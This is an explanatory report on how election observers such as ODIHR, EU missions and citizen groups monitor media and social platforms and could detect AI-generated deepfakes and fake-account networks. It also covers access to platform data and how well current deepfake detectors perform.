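# Whether Election Observers Can Detect and Document AI-Enabled Influence Operations

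## What observers do, and what they would have to find

Election observers impartially gather information about an election, assess it against international standards and national law, and publish their findings. They have traditionally watched how officials register voters and candidates, how parties campaign, how the media cover them, and how polling stations conduct the vote and the count. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion that hides who is behind it or how it works. People who run such operations can now use generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio and video, to fake a recording of a candidate or fill social media with invented citizens, and observers at a polling station can see very little of this.

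### Who observes elections

The main international election observer in Europe, North America and Central Asia is the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), part of the 57-state Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Gomez, Mondon and Grospic (2026), in *Promoting free and fair elections in times of democratic decline*, counted 253 ODIHR observation activities between 2013 and 2023, with 2,708 long-term and 17,067 short-term observers. They add that ODIHR is often the only international body that observes systematically, so many countries have no second foreign team to catch what it misses.

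The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS (2025), explains in its handbook for observers that the EU has sent missions to more than 65 countries since 2000 but usually leaves the OSCE region to ODIHR, whose methods are comparable. Since every EU member state is also in the OSCE, EU missions do not normally observe elections inside the EU. Regional and intergovernmental bodies such as the African Union, the Organization of American States and the Commonwealth Secretariat also send missions, as do private organisations such as the US-based Carter Center and National Democratic Institute (NDI).

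Citizen observers are nonpartisan domestic groups that observe elections in their own country. They follow their own code, the *Declaration of Global Principles for Non-Partisan Election Observation and Monitoring* (2012), which the UN Secretariat, ODIHR and the European Parliament support. In January 2026 NDI published *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters*, a guide to monitoring generative AI for these groups. The guide argues that citizen observers are better placed for this work than foreign observers because they understand local slang and viral trends and remain in the country between elections, when manipulated narratives tend to take root. NDI is not neutral, since it has long worked with such groups, but these advantages are hard to dispute. The guide also reports that funding for citizen observation is shrinking.

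### Principles, phases and publications

Most international observers work under the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005), which the UN's electoral assistance division, NDI and the Carter Center prepared. The number of endorsing organisations has grown from 21 to 54. In December 2025 they met in Geneva and recommitted themselves to the declaration, as they announced in UN Geneva's *Joint Press Statement on the 20th Anniversary Implementation Meeting* (2025).

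Article 4 defines observation as the systematic, comprehensive and accurate gathering of information about electoral laws, processes and institutions, and about "other factors concerning the overall electoral environment", which is broad enough to cover an online campaign. Under article 6, observers examine the process and have no stake in who wins. Their only concern with the result is whether officials report it honestly and on time. EU missions likewise do not validate results, and EU observers accept a code of conduct that requires them to base every conclusion on "well-documented, factual, and verifiable evidence".

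Under Article 12 of the 2005 Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, a mission should go only where the host country has invited it and guarantees access to officials, parties and the news media, freedom of movement, and freedom to publish. A government can keep these promises at a counting centre, but it can rarely open the internal records of a social media company in another country, and the declaration contains no equivalent guarantee from platforms.

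Observers start work well before the campaign. ODIHR sends a needs assessment mission to decide whether to observe and in what format. For Romania's 2024 elections, two ODIHR advisers spent 15 to 19 April meeting officials, parties, media and civil society, according to ODIHR's *Presidential Election, 24 November 2024 and Parliamentary Elections, 1 December 2024* (2024). The EU's equivalent is an exploratory mission. Sometimes the result is a smaller mission. ODIHR's team for Latvia's October 2026 election planned to visit only a few polling stations, according to *Election assessment mission* (2026). Where a full EU mission is not possible, the European Commission may send two to four experts.

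A full mission has a core team in the capital, made up of specialists in subjects such as law, politics and the media. Long-term observers go to the regions, and ODIHR usually sends them six to eight weeks before the vote, according to the overview *Monitoring the Ballot*. Short-term observers arrive a few days before the vote and leave soon after it. As a recent example, ODIHR's *Serbia, Early Parliamentary Elections, 25 October 2026* (2026) describes a plan for 14 core experts, 30 long-term observers and 300 short-term observers. The short-term observers would work in pairs and watch polling stations open, voters vote, and officials count ballots and add up results. Nearly nine in ten members of the mission were there for election day, and dealing with any covert network of accounts would have fallen mainly to the core experts.

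EU missions have a designated social media analyst and a monitoring unit. Marta Temido, chief observer of the 2025 EU mission to the Philippines, told reporters that the mission had 200 observers and separate units for social media and traditional media (GMA News, *EU to watch for foreign meddling in Eleksyon 2025*, 2025).

Missions announce their presence, may issue interim reports, and then publish twice after the vote. ODIHR released its preliminary findings on Serbia the day after the election, with a final report to follow. According to the EEAS, EU missions have 48 hours after polls close to issue a preliminary statement, and the chief observer returns about two months after election day with a final report that includes recommendations. If an online operation surfaces in the last days of a campaign, observers therefore have very little time to examine it before their preliminary statement.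 They also cannot easily assess activity from before they arrived, because EU missions base their assessment of online manipulation mainly on their own monitoring, which covers only the weeks of deployment.

### What AI adds to an influence operation

NDI's guide sorts synthetic political content into four types, largely by what the maker wants from the audience.

Deepfakes are realistic video, images or audio of people saying or doing things they never said or did. Most deepfakes in recent elections were made to discredit a candidate or party, but some mislead people about the vote itself. Before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal from the race. Anyone who believed it had a reason to stay at home or vote for someone else.

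Campaign materials made with AI are meant to persuade or mobilise, often with realistic-looking but obviously untrue images, such as a leader shown as a war hero. Parties have always used dramatic pictures, but AI lets them produce more, faster and more cheaply. The materials may come from a campaign that identifies itself or from an anonymous source.

AI changes an observer's work most in the case of fake accounts. Investigators used to trace a profile picture through a reverse image search to a stock photograph or to the person it was stolen from. A generated face has no original to find. Bot detectors look for signs of automated behaviour, but AI-run accounts can write and respond enough like people to evade detection. Operators often use these accounts for astroturfing, which means simulating grassroots support for a cause that may have little. They can also use a single invented person,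 such as "Anita Pettit", an AI-generated avatar presented as an investigative journalist, which gathered followers and was used to plant news stories across West Africa.

The fourth type is low-quality mass content, which the guide calls AI "slop". This material is silly, absurd or just abundant, and much of it has no political aim. Enough of it can crowd out genuine discussion, and a platform's recommendation system may spread it further because it attracts attention.

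The types overlap, since a fake account can use a deepfaked face and also post slop. NDI therefore advises observers to make separate entries for type, medium, apparent intent, electoral risk and the presence of an AI label.

Two further developments fit the typology less well. The first is AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human help. An operator can use them to create accounts, write posts and publish them across platforms without a person running each account. The second is that a language model can hold a private conversation with a voter and adjust its argument to each reply. NDI's guide deals with chatbots mainly as sources of voter information that may give wrong or inconsistent answers. A chatbot used deliberately to persuade a voter may make no false statements, and the conversation leaves no public post for an observer to collect.

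NDI's staff had seen no systematic AI operation that influenced the outcome of an election by the time they wrote. They also point out that "shallow fakes", pictures or clips altered with ordinary editing software, continue to have similar effects and spread just as widely. In their view, AI mainly makes it even harder to recognise fabricated material and trace its source.

### Four separate findings

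An observer who reports "an AI influence operation that distorted the election" is making four claims. Each needs its own evidence, because proving one does not prove the others.

| Finding | What it establishes | Where the evidence lies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content | AI made or altered a particular recording, image or text | The file and its history | Whether one person or a network spread it |
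| Coordination | Accounts work together while misrepresenting who they are or that they are connected | The accounts' behaviour and shared features | Who runs or pays for them |
| Attribution | A particular person, company or state is behind the operation | Payments, servers, platform records, testimony | Whether it moved any voters |
| Effect | Votes or turnout changed | What voters did, compared with what they would otherwise have done | Whether enough votes changed to alter the result |

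Forensic analysis of the Connolly video could show that the footage was synthetic, but not that a network was behind it, because one prankster with a laptop could have made it. If investigators had found fifty linked accounts promoting the video, they would still have had to find out who controlled them, and an operator can hire a contractor so that investigators can trace the accounts no further than the contractor. Even a signed confession from the sponsor would not show how many people believed the video. Connolly won the election, but the video may still have lost her votes.

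The EU's working documents already separate some of these questions. EODS, the EU-funded project that develops methods and training for EU missions, gives analysts a checklist with separate questions on whether anyone has used AI to harm candidates, on coordinated and automated operations, and on trolls and fake accounts run by hand. The checklist also includes a question about the audience of pages that promote violence or discrimination. However, audience size measures reach, and people can see a post without changing their vote.

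Some simple cases, most of them hypothetical, show why the separation matters in practice.

A party that publishes a labelled AI-made video under its own name is campaigning, not running an influence operation, because the source is known and no account misrepresents itself. Observers may still have something to report. In early 2024, AI-generated images of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as an astronaut and a soldier appeared in political advertisements on Facebook. NDI's staff do not think the images were necessarily meant to deceive, but their prevalence violated the platform's policies on AI in advertising. An observer could report that as a failure of enforcement without alleging a covert campaign.

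A satirical deepfake may be as realistic as a malicious one, and a detection tool has no basis for distinguishing them. The difference is whether somebody presents the clip as real. A clip made as a joke can become deceptive when a stranger crops out the comedian's logo and reposts it as news. An observer then needs to document the reposting as well as the file.

Suppose that two hundred accounts with invented names share an accurate report of a minister's conviction. The report contains nothing fake, but the accounts give readers a false idea of how many fellow citizens care about it. If the profile pictures turn out to be AI-generated, the observer has found synthetic media in the accounts but not in the message, and a careful report would distinguish between the two.

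An influence operation can also run without AI. Paid staff can write every post by hand, steal photographs for their profiles and doctor pictures with ordinary software. Tests for synthetic content would come back negative, so a monitoring project that looked only for AI would miss the operation. The questions about coordination, attribution and effect would be just as serious.

Observers can also make the reverse mistake of finding an operation where there is none. If party headquarters sends its activists a slogan and thousands of them paste it under their own names within minutes, the identical wording and timing can look much like a network of automated accounts in a dataset. Yet nobody has misrepresented anything, and the activists are exercising their freedom of expression. Matching posts are evidence that people acted together, but to call the behaviour inauthentic, an observer needs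 further evidence that the account holders conceal who they are or how they are connected. The case is harder to judge if the party pays the activists and they don't disclose it.

### Information manipulation as the EU missions define it

EU missions look for "information manipulation" online. EODS's *EU EOM Guidelines for Observing Online Election-Related Content* (2025) defines this as patterns of intentional behaviour that aim to manipulate the information environment and could disrupt the free formation of opinion during an election. The actors may be domestic or foreign, working together or alone. Behaviour qualifies because of its "deceptive or manipulative character, rather than its false or misleading content".

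A test of behaviour suits observers for several reasons. It fits the standard they apply, which is a right that belongs to voters. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 25, on the right to take part in public affairs, says that voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". Two hundred invented citizens interfere with that whether or not their message is accurate. The test also keeps a mission out of most arguments over whose political claims are right, where a foreign team would soon lose its reputation for impartiality. And it does not depend on the technology, so it covers the hand-run operation but not the labelled campaign video.

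The definition also requires fewer than all four findings. A mission can report manipulation by a single actor, so it need not prove coordination, and it need not name a sponsor. The behaviour need only have the potential to disrupt, so the mission does not have to prove that it changed votes. This threshold is sensible for a team with a two-day deadline, but it means that readers should not take the phrase "information manipulation" in a mission's report as a claim about who was responsible or what difference it made.

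Attribution to foreign states is the clearest gap. EODS acknowledges that EU missions lack the capacity to monitor foreign manipulation campaigns directly and instead exchange information with other EU initiatives and delegations. Temido told reporters in the Philippines that the core team was analysing foreign interference, among other concerns. The two statements are consistent if the team relied on what others had uncovered, but the public could easily have expected more.

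The definition has two weak points. It requires intent, which an observer can only infer from conduct such as hiding an identity or reposting a fake after a correction. The guidelines also describe information manipulation as relying on "manipulated content", which includes fabricated claims, propaganda and hateful material. A strict reading of that phrase would exclude a true message from fake accounts, while a loose reading could include harsh but open campaigning. The emphasis on deceptive behaviour is the better guide. *Guidelines to observe and assess online election campaigns* (2022), from the organisations behind the 2005 Declaration, adds a related caution that the idea of manipulative interference may inform debate about inauthentic accounts but should not become a pretext for arbitrary deletion of content.

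EODS also asks missions to distinguish manipulation that stays within a small, like-minded group, and probably has limited impact, from material that spreads across platforms as paid content or through an influencer with a large following. Hateful content is an exception because it can set off violence even in a small, closed group.

### Observers and fact-checkers

NDI's guide says that citizen observers "are not engaging in fact-checking". A fact-checker compares a claim with the evidence and publishes a verdict. An observer looks at many posts and accounts over weeks, assesses whether voters could still form their opinions freely and candidates could compete on fair terms, and recommends changes to law or practice. A fact-checker shown the two hundred accounts with their accurate news story would rate the story true and move on, but an observer would still have to assess how the accounts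 affected voters and candidates.

Analysts on EU missions identify a country's fact-checking projects and assess whether they are credible, nonpartisan and professional, and whether platforms cooperate with them. A mission can then use the projects' work, taking that assessment into account, so that its small team does not have to check each rumour itself.

Observers do have to check whether some claims are true, because EODS also instructs missions to watch for false claims about voting procedures or the election administration. Checking these claims requires knowledge of the election's dates, documents and rules, which observers need anyway. They can leave it to others to dispute whether a candidate's promise makes sense or an opponent's record is as bad as an advertisement suggests.

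## Monitoring traditional and social media

Election observers monitor the media to assess whether contestants had fair access to voters and whether voters heard enough to make an informed choice. They developed the method for broadcasters and newspapers, and most of their social media monitoring is adapted from it.

### Counting coverage on television and radio

A monitoring team begins by choosing outlets. *Social Media Monitoring During Elections* (Goldzweig, Lupion and Meyer-Resende, 2019) quotes the EU's 2016 handbook for observers, which calls for a mix of public and private outlets with different political leanings and audiences. The media analyst should also consider regional outlets and those aimed at minorities. Monitors normally follow all prime-time programmes and other election programmes throughout the campaign period. The mission keeps the recordings until it ends.

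The monitors then time the coverage. *Media Monitoring Methodology*, by the Slovak monitoring group MEMO 98, describes using a stopwatch to measure how long each subject on an agreed list appears directly. Monitors record a separate "reference" whenever a presenter or another speaker mentions the subject. If a minister speaks on the evening news for 40 seconds and the newsreader then discusses the minister's plans, the monitor records 40 seconds of direct appearance and one reference.

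Monitors also code the tone of coverage. MEMO 98's monitors rate each item as positive, negative or neutral according to the impression it gives a viewer. *Media Monitoring Methodology*, in the ACE Project's online library on running elections, notes that these ratings remain qualitative judgments even when monitors turn them into figures. Some teams use a scale from +2 for very positive to -2 for very negative. According to the ACE Project, others count the number and variety of sources in each item, which measures more objectively how professional the coverage is but does not show how often each candidate appears. The National Democratic Institute warns in its manual that judgments of tone are more likely to raise questions about a project's methods, so teams need to train their monitors carefully.

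Finally, the analyst compares the figures with the broadcaster's legal duties. Suppose monitors measured 90 minutes for the incumbent and 30 for the challenger in a public channel's news programmes during a presidential election. If the law requires the channel to give the two candidates equal time in its news, the channel has broken the law. If the law only requires "balanced" coverage, the analyst also has to consider, for example, how much of the 90 minutes covered official duties and how other channels treated the same events. The same imbalance on a private channel with no such duty might still concern observers, because voters are entitled to a range of information, but it would not violate national law.

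This method works because the outlets are few, known and public. Goldzweig and colleagues estimate the material at about 100 hours of coverage, compared with millions of posts on social media. A channel's audience is also fairly stable, whereas a social media account may reach a large audience one day and be irrelevant the next. Anyone who doubts a finding can go back to the recording and time the coverage again. The station also has an owner who can be held responsible for what it broadcasts.

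Monitors who have timed all of a channel's prime-time news can also calculate each party's share of it. They have no comparable total for the internet, so 500 misleading posts could be a serious problem or a tiny fraction of the debate.

Content analysis cannot show whether coverage was accurate, as the ACE Project points out. This gap matters for synthetic media, even on television. If a channel broadcast a fake recording of a candidate, a monitor timing coverage would log it as the candidate's own airtime unless somebody recognised the fake.

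### From channels to accounts

International observers were slow to extend this work to social media. Goldzweig and colleagues surveyed eight major observation organisations for their 2019 report and found that the organisations understood the problem but only a few had taken concrete steps. EU missions now follow a detailed procedure from EODS's *Digital Toolkit*.

The mission's social media analyst first chooses three to five platforms, based on how many people use each one, how much political content it carries, and whether tools exist to monitor it. The last criterion is practical, but it can exclude platforms because they are difficult to study. NDI advises citizen observers to decide what they need to find out before they look for tools.

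The analyst then draws up lists of accounts. One list contains official candidates, parties and institutions, which the analyst can find through the electoral commission's register and the candidates' websites. Another contains influencers and political pages with large followings that are not run by people standing for election. A monitoring tool collects what these accounts publish.

The analyst writes keyword queries to find posts by other people. EODS suggests starting with five to ten words, with help from local contacts if necessary, and then searching for related terms. A mission should have at least two queries, one on the election itself, often using the candidates' names, and one on a divisive subject such as corruption or immigration. The analyst checks the results for irrelevant posts and adjusts the wording of the queries.

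Monitoring teams cannot read every post they collect, so they rank posts by views, interactions or a similar measure and examine the top ones, for example 10 a week or 30 a month. Analysts also estimate how much engagement is normal for each platform and type of account. Three million views may be extraordinary in one country but common in another, so each mission sets its own thresholds for "high-impact" and "viral" content.

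The team codes the selected posts by hand, using a codebook that defines each category and gives examples. For campaign topics, EODS recommends about ten categories. A full mission can have six or seven local staff for this work. The smaller expert missions have two at most and normally follow no more than two platforms. They do not usually run keyword queries, so they depend almost entirely on their list of accounts.

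Engagement counts serve the same purpose as a television channel's audience figures, but they are a weaker measure. They show attention to a post, which EODS calls "online impact", but a person who comments on a video may be ridiculing it. Operators can also buy likes and followers.

EODS tells analysts to cross-check their results against monitoring by domestic and international groups, the election authorities and technical assistance programmes. Long-term observers can report on regional campaigns that the mission's team in the capital might miss. Analysts also need to save their evidence promptly, because platforms delete posts and because the data that missions export from a monitoring tool does not include the images. EODS recommends taking screenshots and downloading any important video.

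### How the main guidelines differ

The EU procedure relies more on counting than the approach in ODIHR's *Guidelines for Observation of Election Campaigns on Social Networks* (2021). ODIHR gives the task to the mission's political analyst, with at least one national assistant, and asks for a qualitative account of strategies, topics and tone. The analyst can report basic trends, such as how often contestants post, but should not base the assessment mainly on numbers.

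ODIHR has good reasons for this caution. Different tools can return different data from the same platform. Tools that handle text well may miss images and video, and a sample may leave out whole groups of voters. Phenomena such as information manipulation also have no agreed definition, so two teams could count the same posts and reach different totals. However, readers of a purely qualitative assessment cannot easily tell whether its examples are typical.

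ODIHR tells analysts to include only authentic accounts in the sample, though they can separately assess a fake account that attracts significant public attention. This prevents a mission from making the serious error of attributing an impostor's words to a candidate. It also means that the main sample describes the open campaign, and that a fake account comes to analysts' attention only once it is already prominent.

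In December 2022 the DoP organisations, the bodies that endorse the 2005 Declaration of Principles, agreed on common guidelines. Under these, missions should study the law and the digital context and follow the accounts of important electoral actors "when possible", but each organisation decides how much direct monitoring it can do. The guidelines are firmer on ethics. Observers should follow only public accounts and posts, not use anonymous accounts, and generally anonymise the data they collect. An undercover researcher might learn more about a covert network by joining it, but observers who tried this would be deceiving people and could endanger the mission's reputation.

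The EU guidelines, which EODS updated in March 2025, go further by making information manipulation a separate area of observation. Analysts monitor lists of accounts, hashtags and keywords for attempts to discredit the process or the contestants. They also examine how the material circulates, whether platforms enforce their own rules, and whether the same messages appear at rallies and in traditional media. This last check connects a mission's online and offline work well, since observers at rallies can hear a claim that the analyst has seen online.

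In its 2026 guide for citizen observers, NDI strongly recommends adding AI-generated content to existing social media monitoring instead of setting up a separate project. A group that already labels posts as "undermining confidence in the electoral process" would keep that label and add another for material that appears to be AI-generated. NDI also suggests recording when accounts were created, when they post, and how content moves between platforms. It advises groups to test their labels during a quieter period before the election and not to catalogue every AI-generated joke.

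| Guidance | Main sample | Role of counting | Treatment of fake accounts and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIHR, 2021 | Authentic accounts of contestants, institutions and influencers | Secondary to qualitative assessment | Prominent fakes assessed separately |
| DoP organizations, 2022 | Public accounts of key actors, where a mission has the means | Left to each organisation | Fake accounts and artificial content named as concerns |
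| EODS, 2025 | Account lists, hashtags and keywords | Combined with qualitative analysis | Manipulation a separate area of observation |
| NDI, 2026 | Chosen after a local risk assessment | Codes and measures of reach | AI codes added to existing categories |

NDI's approach is sensible for groups with little money, and it lets them compare AI-generated posts with other posts that make the same claim. If both kinds spread equally well, the group has a reason to focus on the claim rather than on how the posts were made. But labeling posts as AI-generated only describes posts the team has already collected, so it doesn't help the team find hidden accounts.

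The figures also need careful wording. Suppose that monitors code the 300 most-viewed posts of a campaign and mark 36 as AI-generated. They can report that AI-generated material made up 12% of those posts, but not 12% of the whole online campaign, because the share could be much higher or lower among posts that few people saw.

Reliable platform labels would make the coding easier. But NDI cites a June 2025 study by the research group AI Forensics, which found that TikTok and Instagram did not sufficiently label AI content in Spain, Germany and Poland. Monitors who counted only labelled posts would therefore count too few, and if they judged posts by eye, they would have the difficulty of detecting deepfakes.

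### What missions do not monitor

The DoP organizations acknowledge that missions cannot monitor online platforms exhaustively, because there is too much content and it spreads too fast. They add that some findings about an online campaign may not be generalisable. NDI asks observers to tell the public what they did and did not monitor. Readers need this information to interpret a finding such as "observers found little manipulation", which means something quite different if observers followed two platforms rather than five.

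Private messages are the largest deliberate omission from monitoring. The 2022 guidelines exclude messaging networks, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Viber and Messenger, for privacy and data protection reasons. They treat any attempt to enter private conversations or groups as outside a mission's mandate. ODIHR and EODS also exclude messaging services from their social media monitoring.

Observers have good reason to stay out of private conversations, but people who run influence operations can exploit this. Goldzweig and colleagues reported that campaigners in Brazil may have become more active on WhatsApp after Facebook and Twitter acted against disinformation networks on their services. A mission that sees less manipulation on the platforms it monitors therefore cannot be sure that manipulation has fallen overall.

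Foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is by definition the work of a foreign state or an actor linked to one. EU missions cannot monitor foreign operations directly, and EODS says they cannot establish who is responsible for suspicious activity. It says they should therefore report the techniques and impact they observe without classifying a case as FIMI.

### Two hundred known accounts and five thousand new ones

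In a hypothetical test of this method against a covert network, a mission follows 200 accounts belonging to candidates, parties, news outlets and influencers. Three weeks before the vote, an operator creates 5,000 accounts with invented names and AI-generated faces. The accounts spread a false claim that election officials have already filled in the results. Each account publishes four posts a day, and each post receives about 50 views.

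Each day the network publishes 20,000 posts and gets a million views, although many of the views may come from the same people. The account list records none of this because it includes none of the new accounts, and it would still record nothing if the operator had created 50,000 of them.

The mission can detect the message if a listed account repeats it. Suppose that on the sixth day, a candidate who normally gets 30,000 views makes the same claim in a video that gets 400,000. The video rises to the top of the weekly sample, and the analyst codes it as a false claim about the election administration. The mission can now compare the claim with the official procedure and look for earlier versions, but it has not yet identified the network. From the listed accounts alone, the candidate would appear to be the source, and the mission would need more evidence to know whether the candidate was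 working with the operator or had believed a post.

An analyst could also notice the network if it promotes a listed account. If a party's posts usually attract 1,000 interactions and one receives an extra 5,000 likes from the new accounts, that post will stand out. The analyst might then check who liked it, but a hurried analyst might conclude that the post was popular and give it more space in the report. Sampling by engagement lets an operator with enough fake accounts influence what the mission reads.

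Observers can also easily miss comments. EODS tells analysts who want only an account's own posts to filter out comments when they set up a list in SentiOne, the commercial tool that EU missions use. The filter separates the candidate's words from those of other users, but 5,000 accounts could fill the discussion under a listed page without appearing in the list's data.

A keyword query is more likely to find the network, since it does not depend on who is posting. Suppose a query about the election returns 100,000 posts in a day, including all 20,000 from the network. If the team reads only the ten most-viewed posts, it will still find nothing, because a post with 50 views will not rank near the top. A random sample of 200 posts from the same results would include about 40 from the network on average. The analysts would probably notice how common the claim was, and if they checked the profiles,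 they might see that many of the accounts had joined in the same few weeks.

Missions could therefore partly fill this gap by reading a small random sample alongside the most popular posts. This would take staff time, and it would not prove that the 40 authors were connected, because many real people open accounts before an election and some of them repeat false claims.

The operator can also evade the query by using AI to rewrite the claim thousands of times without the analyst's search terms, or to have it spoken in a video. In its advice on hate speech, EODS notes that keyword searches give weaker results on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, where most content is not text.

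EODS recognises that a large number of posts with small audiences may influence an election. To find manipulation, it recommends searching for keywords, looking for content that spreads unusually far, and watching accounts already known for manipulation. This is better than relying on a list, but the network in this example has no history, and none of its posts spreads far. Also, if observers monitor known offenders but can't explain how they chose the accounts, people may reasonably question their neutrality.

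A mission might hear about the network of 5,000 fake accounts from a local fact-checker or citizen group before its own tools detected anything. It could then add the accounts to those it followed and examine them. Without a warning, the mission could truthfully report that it had seen no coordinated manipulation among the accounts it followed, and voters might find that reassuring even though the network had been active throughout.

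### Access to platform data

Account lists and keyword queries both depend on what data platforms let outsiders collect, and platforms have become more restrictive. In 2019 some observers could still hope to get access to CrowdTangle, a tool that tracked posts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit. Facebook had bought it in 2016 and, as Goldzweig and colleagues reported, offered it only to selected partners. Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed it in August 2024.

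Election monitors follow candidates with SentiOne and similar listening tools, which businesses use to follow discussion of their brands. EODS warns that SentiOne collects only from public sources and may miss personal Facebook profiles, including those that are public and verified. If a candidate campaigns from a personal profile instead of an official page, the campaign may be missing from a mission's data. NDI reports that listening software is becoming more expensive for civic groups.

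Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which holds public posts from Meta's platforms. Researchers at universities and non-profit institutions can apply to use it. A citizen observer group can therefore try to qualify, but it needs to apply well before the campaign.

TikTok opened a research interface in 2023, first to academics in the United States and then to researchers in Europe, and both groups must apply for access. NDI found few readily available automated tools for TikTok, and many researchers monitor it by hand. Twitter, now X, had long been one of the easiest platforms to study, but in 2023 it ended free access to its data interface for academics. Its terms also prohibit scraping (the automated copying of pages) without permission.

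Democracy Reporting International's *Retrospective Insights* (2025), the programme for a roundtable of monitoring groups, asked participants how they were adapting to reduced data access and whether they needed new skills now that many easy-to-use tools were unavailable.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act provides the strongest legal right to platform data. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and has separate rules for public and non-public data.

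Article 40(12) requires companies to give researchers access to data that is already public on their platforms, without undue delay and in real time where technically possible. The researchers may belong to non-profit organisations and do not need a university post. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need. They must also use the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which the act defines to include negative effects on elections and civic discourse.

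Article 40(4) requires a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its EU base, to vet researchers who want non-public data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, such as a university or an institute whose main purpose is research. Detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. Once the regulator makes a request, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator then has another 15 days to decide. Those steps alone could take up half of a mission's time in the country, so the procedure suits research after an election better than monitoring during one.

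Platforms have not always respected these rights. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching the act, including by obstructing researchers' access.

The act does not mention election observers, so whether they qualify depends on who they are and where the election takes place. A non-profit citizen group that studies an election in an EU country has a good claim to public data if it meets the conditions. To request non-public data, it would normally need to work with a university or research institute. ODIHR also observes elections in EU countries, but as an intergovernmental body it would have to show that its analysts count as researchers under the act.

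EU missions are in a weaker position because they normally work outside the EU. Article 40 covers risks within the EU, so it gives an EU mission in Africa or Asia no general right to data about the local election. Citizen observers in those countries have the same problem. They can use commercial tools, collect posts by hand or apply to the platforms' voluntary programmes, whose terms the companies can change.

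Data on political advertising has also become harder to find, mainly inside the EU. Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements there in autumn 2025, shortly before new EU transparency rules began to apply on 10 October. Both companies said the rules were too difficult to implement. Observers could previously use the companies' political ad libraries to see who paid for an advertisement and roughly how much. If a sponsor now presents a political message as ordinary advertising, observers cannot rely on a political label to find it.

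Observers still have one resource, the public, searchable record of advertisements that Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to keep. Each advertisement must stay in the record until a year after it last appears. The record must name the advertiser and the payer and give the number of people reached. It does not have to include the price, so it is of limited help to observers checking a party's spending.

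Outside the EU, the ad libraries have gaps. EODS lists only about a dozen non-EU countries and territories where Google provides political ad data, including Brazil, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Meta's library is not available everywhere either. Both companies give ranges instead of exact figures for spending and views. Only Meta lets users search by keyword, which is how an observer would find an advertisement from an unknown sponsor. Telegram carries advertisements but has no public library of them. TikTok says it does not allow political advertising, but political actors have used influencers there. Where Meta has not fully introduced its library, EODS advises missions not to monitor advertising by hand, because they lack the time and staff.

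## Establishing that a recording or image is synthetic

Observers who classify a post as AI-generated need evidence that a sceptical candidate or journalist can check. They can run software that looks for signs of AI generation, read any information that the generating tool attached to the file, or investigate where the file came from and whether the event it depicts happened.

Observers should first decide what they mean by "synthetic". Someone may use AI to generate an entire video, put a cloned voice over genuine footage of a rally, or sharpen a genuine but blurry photograph. A detector might flag all three, even though the sharpened photograph may accurately show what happened. Observers should therefore specify which part of the file AI made or changed.

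### Automated detectors

Developers train a detector on large sets of genuine and generated files to separate them statistically, often by fine detail that people don't notice. The detector gives each new file a score, and the vendor or user chooses the score above which a file counts as fake. A high score means that the file resembles the synthetic files used in training, but it doesn't show who made the file or whether its message is false. A low score is weaker evidence, because a synthetic file may also score low if it came from a generator not represented in the training data or lost its traces when a platform compressed it.

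Many published tests of detectors use clean files straight from a generator. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and suspected deepfakes that had circulated on social media, mostly in the United States. The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The best detector from academia or government reached about 75% on images and 74% on videos. Four of nine commercial tools exceeded 90% on images, but the best of the three tested on videos reached only 78%. At its standard setting, that tool classified 66% of the fake videos as real.

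Simple accuracy figures from this test can mislead, because about 86% of the images were fake. A program that called every image fake would have been right 86% of the time, and only four of the nine commercial tools beat it. None of the three tools tested on videos beat the equivalent program. Some detectors work only on faces, so they can't help with a fabricated video of someone stealing a ballot box. Lin and colleagues ran the commercial tests in September 2025, and vendors update their tools often, so the ranking of products has probably changed.

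Compression is a common reason detectors fail. *DailyBench* (2026), a benchmark of images from recent generators, suggests that compression suppresses the fine, high-frequency traces that many detectors depend on. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports a test of five detectors on progressively compressed images. When the JPEG quality setting fell from 100 to 30, one detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on genuine and generated images, fell from 91.3% to 74.7%. The paper's new detector fell only from 92.8% to 90.4%, so developers can reduce the problem, although others still need to repeat that result. Shrinking images to half size badly hurt one older detector but hardly affected another.

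*TextRich* (2026), which covers posters and screenshots made with GPT-Image-2, also found that compression sharply reduced detection of these text-heavy images. A false voting notice or faked result sheet would be the same sort of image.

Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that further compression and blurring made little difference to most detectors. They suggest that processing on social media had already removed most of what these changes would remove. Observers should therefore test the earliest copy they can find. Observers choosing a detector should ask for results on screenshots and reposted files, which many standard tests omit, according to *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026). *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) describes a more demanding test with 36 types of alteration.

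Audio gives an investigator less to examine than video, since a leaked phone call has no lips, shadows or visible background. *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran a competition to detect fake speech, using genuine speech from 11,299 people and fake speech from 47 generation methods or conditions. The recordings covered 96 languages and included added noise, compression and other distortions. The winning system scored 90.7% on macro-F1, which weights performance on genuine and fake speech equally.

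The detectors have some serious weaknesses that don't show up in that average. The top five systems caught only 73% of the clips from one generator. They caught between 83% and 87% of fakes that had been played aloud and recorded again, as happens when somebody "leaks" a call by holding one phone up to another. They also rejected many genuine recordings. On one collection of real speech, the best of the five accepted 80% of recordings as genuine and the worst accepted 17%. A candidate caught on a poor-quality but authentic recording could easily find a detector that labels it fake.

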